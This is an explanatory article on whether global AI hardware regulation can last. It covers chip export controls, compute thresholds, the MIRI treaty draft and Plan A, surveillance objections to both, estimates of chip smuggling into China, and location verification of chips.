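# Global hardware regulation for AI: whether it can last, and what a first serious law does for later ones

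## What hardware regulation of AI is, and what it would mean for it to last

Hardware regulation of AI covers the specialised chips that run AI systems, the factories that make those chips and the data centres that house them. It leaves the models and their uses to other laws. Some of this regulation already exists. For example, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have proposed many further measures, including worldwide chip registers, data centre inspections and limits on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Many critics doubt that such controls can last. Some supporters reply that even a flawed or short-lived control can make better ones easier to adopt later.

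### Why regulators look to chips

A developer needs three technical inputs to build an AI model: data for the model to learn from, algorithms (the methods and code), and compute (the computing power used for training). Developers measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is the car's speed.

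More compute has reliably produced more capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months for thirteen years, a 350-million-fold rise. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so whoever could assemble the most hardware could build the strongest models.

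The same paper gives the standard argument that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs, based on four properties.

- Large-scale training is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- Chips are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and while one developer occupies it nobody else can. A published algorithm, by contrast, costs nothing to copy, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method.
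- Compute is quantifiable. Chips have known specifications and an inspector can count them.
- A handful of firms control the key steps of production.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four. They rate data, algorithms and human talent "high" on none.

This case has gaps. A satellite image can reveal a data centre but not what its owner is computing, and a determined builder might hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. The case is also much weaker for the use of models than for their training, because a finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and thieves can copy it. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to regulate development, since regulators may be unable to control the copies of a dangerous model once it exists.

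### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Advanced chips begin with photolithography, in which a machine uses light to transfer a pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. The most precise machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology that the Dutch manufacturer ASML describes as "unique to ASML" (*Our products*). *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each of these machines has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on some 5,100 suppliers. An older generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), can make chips down to the "7 nanometre" class (a label for a manufacturing generation; smaller is more advanced). China has no EUV machines because export controls have kept them out since 2019, and the most advanced chips it makes are 7 nanometre. The Taiwanese company TSMC began producing 7 nanometre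 chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nanometre chips.

TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip fabrication, the research group Epoch AI estimates. Besides the processor TSMC makes, an AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, supplied by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and advanced packaging, also done by TSMC, to join the memory to the processor (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Memory production also depends on lithography, and SK Hynix plans to buy around $8 billion of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) equipment by the end of 2027 (Garg, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*, 2026).

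Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of the leading AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 they used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor output. Most of the remaining processor output went into phones, personal computers and other products. A limit on high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would therefore affect almost only AI, while a limit on processor wafers would affect phone makers first.

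The chain ends at the data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A regulator could therefore reach most of it by dealing with five firms. But Epoch AI also estimates that manufacturers had by then sold chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, so the share outside the five firms is still equivalent to several million H100s.

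### The instruments

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, catalogues twenty mechanisms and rates how ready each one is. Most are versions of six instruments:

- Export controls forbid firms to sell listed chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers without a licence.
- Registration and tracking give each chip an identity and a record of its holders from factory to scrapyard. Some designs also check a chip's location by timing its replies to distant servers, since no signal travels faster than light.
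- Compute thresholds set an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a duty applies, such as reporting or testing.
- Inspections send people into data centres and chip factories, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants.
- On-chip mechanisms are circuits or firmware that count a chip's operations, report on them, or disable the chip when its licence runs out.
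- Caps on supply limit how many AI chips factories may make, how many one party may hold, or how many new factories may open.

Thresholds have the longest record in law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it separately covered clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the reporting threshold in just under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A limit on training compute is strictly a rule about a model, but it becomes hardware regulation when it counts chips or when inspectors use the chips to check what a developer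 reports. Pistillo and colleagues recommend treating any threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and updating it, because compute is only a rough measure of danger.

Export controls, physical inspection and the reporting of training runs are usable now, but on-chip metering is not. Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and a further four years to reach enough chips. A treaty between rivals would depend most on tools that, like metering, are not ready. Two proposals for a global regime would each combine several instruments. One is an agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and the other is a scheme known as Plan A.

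### Three standards of success

Whether hardware regulation "works" depends on what its makers want from it, and people who disagree about it often have different aims in mind. At least three standards are in play:

1. Prevention: the regime keeps dangerous training out of reach for good.
2. Delay: the regime postpones dangerous training by a stated number of years, compared with what would have happened without it.
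3. Assurance: the regime gives each rival good grounds to believe that the others are keeping the rule, or a timely warning that they are not.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, separates prevention from delay. Suppose a dangerous training run needs $D$ FLOP on the day a regime begins, and that a covert project, a secret programme on hidden chips, can muster only $h$. Suppose also that better algorithms divide the need by a factor $g$ every year. The project catches up after $t$ years, when $D/g^t = h$, which gives

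$$t = \frac{\ln(D/h)}{\ln g}.$$

If the project starts with a hundredth of the compute it needs, and the need falls threefold a year, then $t$ is about 4.2 years. This regime doesn't prevent the project, but it meets a target of four years' delay, provided that without the regime the project could have bought the chips it needed at the start. Stricter policing that cuts the hidden stock to a tenth adds about 2.1 years, and the next tenfold cut adds the same again. As long as $g$ stays above one and the project keeps any chips at all, stricter policing can delay the project but not prevent it.

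The value of a four-year delay depends on how it is used. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, recall that seven years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material and the speech by President Eisenhower that started serious talks. The IAEA's statute took three more years to negotiate and another to come into force. Four years would be too short for a similar process, or for on-chip metering, which may need five and a half to eight years.

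Assurance is a different test because it depends on what rivals can see. If inspectors would probably find the covert project within a year, the other parties get about three years' warning. If inspectors would probably miss it, the same 4.2-year delay offers little reassurance, since nobody else knows whether the project has started. Ansari argues that governance hardware should meet a similar standard: a state that tampers with its chips should leave evidence that others can find later, even if nothing stops the tampering. Export controls show how much the standards can differ, since they may slow a rival for years while giving the seller almost no information about what that rival is training.

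### The argument against durability

Durability is the length of time for which a control keeps dangerous training out of reach of those it is meant to stop. The case that it will be short has four premises, any one of which could end a regime:

1. Chips leak. Smugglers, front companies and resellers in third countries pass controlled hardware to people whom the rules exclude.
2. The compute needed shrinks. Developers find methods that reach the same capability with less training, until a run fits under the threshold or on a hidden cluster.
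3. Uncontrolled hardware catches up. A country outside the regime builds its own chip industry, or developers learn to train on machines that nobody tracks.
4. Governments stop enforcing. A new administration repeals the rule, a party leaves the agreement, or officials let breaches pass.

In the calculation above, leaks and rival hardware raise $h$, and $g$ measures algorithmic progress. If a government stops enforcing the regulation, the delay ends that day, whatever the other numbers are. This can happen quickly. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, and in November 2026 *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) still listed whether the United States should sell chips to China first.

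A premise can also be true but slow to take effect. Low and colleagues used ASML's history to forecast large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s and of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. A month later, Chen (2026), in *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools*, reported that China had begun to manufacture immersion DUV machines. That is some evidence for a faster timetable, but the forecast concerns large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometres, and a first production run is well short of that. The evidence for faster progress on EUV is weaker. A Shanghai start-up has unveiled a prototype light source and promises to commercialise it in three to five years, but the experts in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. If they are right, a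 regime that aims at permanent prevention would fail because of the third premise, but one that aims at a ten-year delay would be largely unaffected, at least for EUV.

The argument therefore also depends on how fast each premise takes effect. Without those rates, it shows that a regime will end, which is enough to argue against regulation as prevention, but not that it will end too soon to be useful. The premises also interact. A government can respond to leaks with closer tracking and to better algorithms with lower thresholds. But each step brings more ordinary users under the rules, and Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale computing out altogether. Tightening the rules therefore reduces political support, so the problems described by the other three premises tend to add to the fourth.

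According to the argument from precedent, a major regulation, even a flawed one, can make later, better measures more feasible. If so, part of its value comes from how it affects the likelihood and quality of those measures, besides its direct effects.

A control that is soon repealed has limited direct benefit, but it may have other benefits that last longer. Ansari regards the revoked Executive Order 14110 as an example because it showed that governments can administer reporting rules based on compute, although nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if someone was determined to cheat. A control that will not last may therefore still be worth adopting for what it makes possible, unless it also entrenches a weak approach and blocks a better one.

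## Two proposals for a global regime and how they would operate

The two most detailed proposals for a global regime begin with a bargain between the United States and China, and require the two governments to know where nearly all the world's AI chips are. The MIRI draft agreement would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make it safe, while Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let AI become more capable on a timetable that both countries control.

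### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the authors fear that building it with current methods would lead to human extinction. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the regime day to day. The authors concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

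The treaty treats training runs according to their size:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it bans them.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers need no permission.

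Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and nobody can recall the ones already released for download. The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the main ceiling would still stop frontier development. It is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the compute the treaty would allow.

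The rules on chips would apply to any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, meaning more processing performance than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and list every such cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters above the threshold would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Any later transfer would need 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

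Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> in under three hours. Knowing where such a data centre is would therefore be of little use unless somebody also monitored its use. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips, since training currently needs much more bandwidth than inference (running a finished model). If the Technical Body could not verify how an operator was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

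New chips would be tracked from the factory through memory, packaging and assembly until they were installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could trade chips fairly freely, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consent, because otherwise a country could join, build up a chip industry and leave. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

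Scher and colleagues argue that controls on chips would fail without controls on research, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. Their proposed treaty would restrict work on more efficient training, on training spread across scattered machines, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where people who used to do restricted work are now employed, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such checks conceivable. But they admit that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

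A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with a limit of 20 a year in any one country. If the Council approved the inspection by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The consensus rule would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of its own territory. But both countries would run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the Technical Body learned, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. These measures would help to expose a secret American or Chinese project even if the country responsible vetoed an inspection.

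Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware. The agreement has no end date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment. The authors did not readily find a condition this strict in earlier treaties. The restrictions could last for decades. The authors suggest that governments might lift them once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend).

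### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as a year-by-year story, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act in time. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), roughly as follows.

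1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They order the few companies that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and both send auditors to check.
2. They locate the existing chips, mostly from sales records and the size and power use of large data centres. The authors estimate that each side could locate 98.5 per cent of the other's chips.
3. Chip owners move their hardware to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where the other side's auditors check the monitoring equipment. Eventually either government could halt the chips at any time.
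4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling. Both governments raise it at the same rate and at the same time, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.
5. In the mid-2030s both countries pause at AI about as able as the best human minds. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, if the governments are confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give them the final say over dangerous powers such as the use of nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders still make ordinary policy. Work on superintelligence follows.

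Other countries would accept the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The authors hurry through these stages because they expect the agreement to break down eventually.

Alexander describes the arrangement as "trustless", meaning that each side should be safe even if the other cheats as much as it can. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He adds that, according to the project's own assessment of verification, many essential systems do not exist and some core work has not begun. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for on-chip controls that a state could not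 defeat. In the meantime, their draft relies on resident inspectors, a cruder approach that a government could start sooner.

Plan A also has no settled way to resolve disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban in both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that each country would gain the power to cripple the other's economy, with no agreed procedure for settling disputes before using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the current situation, and invited better proposals.

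The MIRI draft's procedure begins with a complaint and a reply within five days, but it ends at a Council where either power can block a decision. After a deadlock over a new training method, the MIRI draft keeps the method off the approved list, so no large run may use it, whereas in Plan A's example the method stays legal until both presidents agree to ban it.

### The two regimes compared

| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
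|---|---|---|
| What it caps | Training compute, at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and research on algorithms and chips | The capability of models, under a ceiling that rises over time |
| What happens to chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go to declared sites; the Council may limit production | Nearly all AI chips go to audited data centres, and the total keeps growing |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body and national intelligence services | Each side's auditors, in the other's data centres and chip factories |
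| How it would end | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, with no date set | A pause in the mid-2030s, then a handover to aligned AI around 2040 |

Unlike a capability ceiling, a compute cap can be checked before training starts, because inspectors can estimate the total compute from the chips and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues say that they too would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Models under a compute cap can grow more capable as methods improve, so the draft allows the Technical Body to test approved models and lower the threshold.

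Plan A also leaves more hardware in the world. Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, calls the extra data centres "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them over to building stronger AI if the regime collapsed. The MIRI draft has a smaller version of this risk because it lets existing chips keep running old models. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and their supply chain instead, but judged that strong verification could make this unnecessary. With the chips and supply chain gone, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of current AI.

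### Limiting chips and letting algorithms improve

The AI Futures Project would slow algorithmic progress mainly through regulation, and some readers doubt that regulators could do it. One commenter on the project's announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. In this scenario, academics suspect the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter thought such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments far more to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

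Another commenter proposed a variant called Plan A*, in which governments would tightly restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. The commenter expected researchers with little compute to improve them slowly, and thought that this plan alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The estimate depends heavily on that slowdown. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after 15 years a fixed stock of chips could do work that would take about 14 million times as much compute today. A third participant claimed, without offering evidence, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. If that is right, scarcity would slow research a good deal.

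*Additional research for Plan A* accepts that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms, but argues that a secret project can use better algorithms as soon as someone publishes them, whereas it cannot obtain more chips so easily. Plan A therefore restrains algorithms and lets the legal stock of compute grow.

In the earlier invented example, a covert project catches up after about 4.2 years. If regulators halve the pace of algorithmic improvement, the most the sceptical commenter thought possible, that delay doubles to about 8.4 years. To achieve the same delay by policing chips alone, they would have to cut the project's hidden stock to a hundredth of its size. Even crude limits on algorithmic research could therefore delay a hidden project substantially. Plan A* looks better if the main danger is that companies will openly ignore research rules.

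A more drastic variant would destroy many existing chips, the advanced chip factories and the machines that supply them. Its proponent estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive a failed agreement. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much bigger advantage in a world with few other chips.

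### Would the rules need a surveillance state?

Many critics of Plan A objected to the monitoring itself. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that the plan would hand the two governments "real-time universal monitoring of all compute". Alexander replied in July 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He distinguishes the direct harm of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it. A ban on cocaine, for example, directly deprives people of cocaine, but it has also led to no-knock police raids and drug cartels. He guesses that Plan A's chip rules would directly raise prices by a few per cent, and he sees no reason why enforcing them would resemble a drug war.

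Alexander prefers to compare chip regulation with American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall, which are legal but potentially addictive. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also keep their stock secure and record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients put up with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most other people never notice the rules. Chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies, so he expects them to be easier to regulate. He guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance.

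Alexander also points to rules the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling some chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to identify their customers, certify the customers' physical security and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. He recalls no complaints about them from the people who call Plan A dystopian.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a register of factories, buyers and data centres must lead to police in people's homes, but it doesn't cover everything in the two proposals. A pharmacy's records show who bought a drug, while a data centre that runs AI handles whatever people type into it. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A's monitoring would make nearly all of that text physically accessible to governments in readable form. The plan provides for "zero data retention", under which companies keep no record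 of users' queries, but it limits the full guarantee to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee would apply to up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no guarantee. At those limits, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total.

Defenders of Plan A answer that the American government can already obtain conversations stored on company servers. But it generally has to go to the company with a reason now, whereas Plan A would give it access to the hardware. This seems to be the most serious form of the surveillance objection, and the comparison with medicines does not resolve it.

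The comparison also doesn't address the MIRI draft's research rules, which involve monitoring people. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which they consider a worse threat to liberty than inspections. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly near. Alexander has an easier case to make on timing because he expects governments to adopt Plan A only once the danger is obvious, around 2028 or 2029 in the scenario.

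Another objection is that AI chips are general-purpose. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that uranium enrichment looks nothing like a household activity, whereas AI chips are improved versions of processors that billions of people own. Other readers replied that the chips are already quite specialised and that the law often draws arbitrary lines. American food inspectors, for example, tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. However, food producers have no financial reason to add rodent hair, while a chipmaker could profit from a design that fell just short of the legal definition. Regulators might then widen the definition until it covered ordinary computers.

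The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem because it counts a cluster's total capacity, whatever kind of chip is in it. Home computers could still reach the limit one day if chips kept improving, or become dangerous below it if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable to monitor consumer machines, and they propose limits on research partly to avoid having to do so. Rejecting those limits in the name of liberty would make it harder to leave home computers unmonitored.

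Plan A might restrict consumer hardware directly. Alexander notes that laptops don't contain H100s, which cost $40,000 each. But Plan A estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train a frontier model. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would cap it with tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or do both. Alexander describes this as a brief tax that may never be necessary. But he also says that consumer computing power would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, even without an AI boom. Plan A would still be in force then, so critics are right to treat the restriction as part of the proposal.

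It is also unclear how a chip could be made unable to train AI, because graphics and AI both rely on large amounts of matrix arithmetic. Some readers feared software locks that would restrict what people may do with their own computers. Others thought it would be enough to make consumer chips inefficient at training, and one said that the lack of specialised chips already makes a training run about ten times as expensive. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would offset a tenfold increase in expense in about two years. Inefficiency alone would therefore not protect the regime for long, and regulators would be under pressure to adopt the locks.

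Alexander concedes most on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Plan A would ban the training of new ones after 2030. He calls this a real loss of freedom, though he suspects that companies may by then have stopped giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train. The plan would instead make companies publish their research, so that others with similar compute could build comparable models. The authors predict that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

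*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this would be a poor substitute. A medium-sized company can run an open-weight model on its own servers, where no supplier sees its data. People who never run one still benefit from having the option, much as they benefit from strong encryption.

Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work tolerably without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention. The two provisions that do the most harm to privacy may therefore be unnecessary. But the governments that sign the deal would decide which provisions to keep, and one participant in the discussion asked why China would agree to the privacy guarantees at all. Alexander also worries that a government might adopt the ban but drop the duty to publish research. Kokotajlo answers that governments could abuse the alternatives too, and that Plan A would at least give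 more companies and countries access to advanced AI.

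## Smuggled chips and secret data centres

Both the MIRI draft and Plan A depend on finding nearly all the world's AI chips, and the first premise of the argument against durability is that chips escape controls. Most of the evidence comes from the American export controls on China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China almost four years after those controls began. The dispute is now mostly about how many chips get through.

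### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of chip smuggling into China. Smugglers' sales are unreported, so the paper estimates the total with two models, one of diversion, when chips leave the lawful supply chain, and one of resale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two models should give roughly the same total.

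The diversion model begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had about 50,000 fewer chips at its sites than it had imported. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers in China.

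The researchers therefore discount the list. They count at least half of the Supermicro total, treat the Megaspeed gap as anything from zero to the full 50,000 chips, and assume that about four-fifths of the reporting is accurate. Then they divide by a detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that has come to light:

$$S = \frac{rA}{d}$$

Here $S$ is the total that smugglers moved, $A$ is the amount alleged, $r$ is the share of $A$ that reached China, and $d$ is the detection rate. With $d$ at about 25 per cent, the model gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

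Nobody has measured the detection rate, $d$, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the diversion model. Epoch AI drew on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), and reasoned that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note puts the upper end at 60. By a rough calculation, the evidence that yields an estimate of 530,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent would yield 1.3 million at 10 per cent and 165,000 at 80 per cent.

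The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year and dealers handling about 82 per cent of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is wide because the number of dealers and their sales are both uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the error.

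Blending the two models, with more weight on diversion, gives the main estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's AI compute.

The interval is probably too narrow. Averaging the two estimates treats their errors as unrelated, which shrinks the spread and puts the lower end above that of either model. But some of the same chips may appear in both models, and both rely partly on the same journalism.

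Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the flow in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from that figure and projected the trade through 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own results in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
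|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Much of the gap comes from the kind of chip. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, which count for more because they are faster. The chip counts are closer, at 378,000 and 466,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS method and reuses several of its assumptions. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

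By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggling increased its stock by a little over half. That is plainly a failure if the aim was to keep the chips out, but a more modest one if the aim was to delay China. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smuggled chips let China catch up about five months sooner, or about nine at the top of the range for smuggling.

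Leakage also changes with the rules and their enforcement. Epoch AI's estimate tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the United States tightened its controls in April 2025, which made smuggling more profitable. The researchers think the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may reduce the flow. Their figures leave out Chinese customers' renting of foreign data centres, which American rules generally permit.

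### Checking where a chip is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces the controls. It works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and some checks abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Once a chip has left the country, BIS usually has no routine way to learn where it is.

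Location verification is meant to supply one. In the version that has attracted most interest, a trusted server sends a message, or "ping", to a chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that the server knows which chip has answered, and the server times the round trip. The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance $r$:

$$r \le \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time the round trip took and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in London gets a genuine reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

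*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended this approach over satellite positioning (GPS). A timed reply locates a chip much less precisely than GPS but is harder to fake, and an export regulator mainly needs to know which country the chip is in. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

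In a 2026 assessment, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes pings. CSET judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the assessment, explained the findings to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

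The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two remaining methods, pings and inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a few inspections, which Feldgoise considers especially useful for following up a suspicious result.

Feldgoise says location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He also thinks no enforcement system can stop smuggling completely, and says the realistic aim is to find and break up the large operations. The checks can flag a chip that fails to reply, but they can't establish why it didn't reply or what any chip is computing.

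Even so, wide use of location checks would improve the smuggling estimates. Regulators could follow a known set of exported chips and see what share stopped confirming their location. Some of those chips would be broken or disconnected, so the share would overstate smuggling at first. But this measurement could replace a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion.

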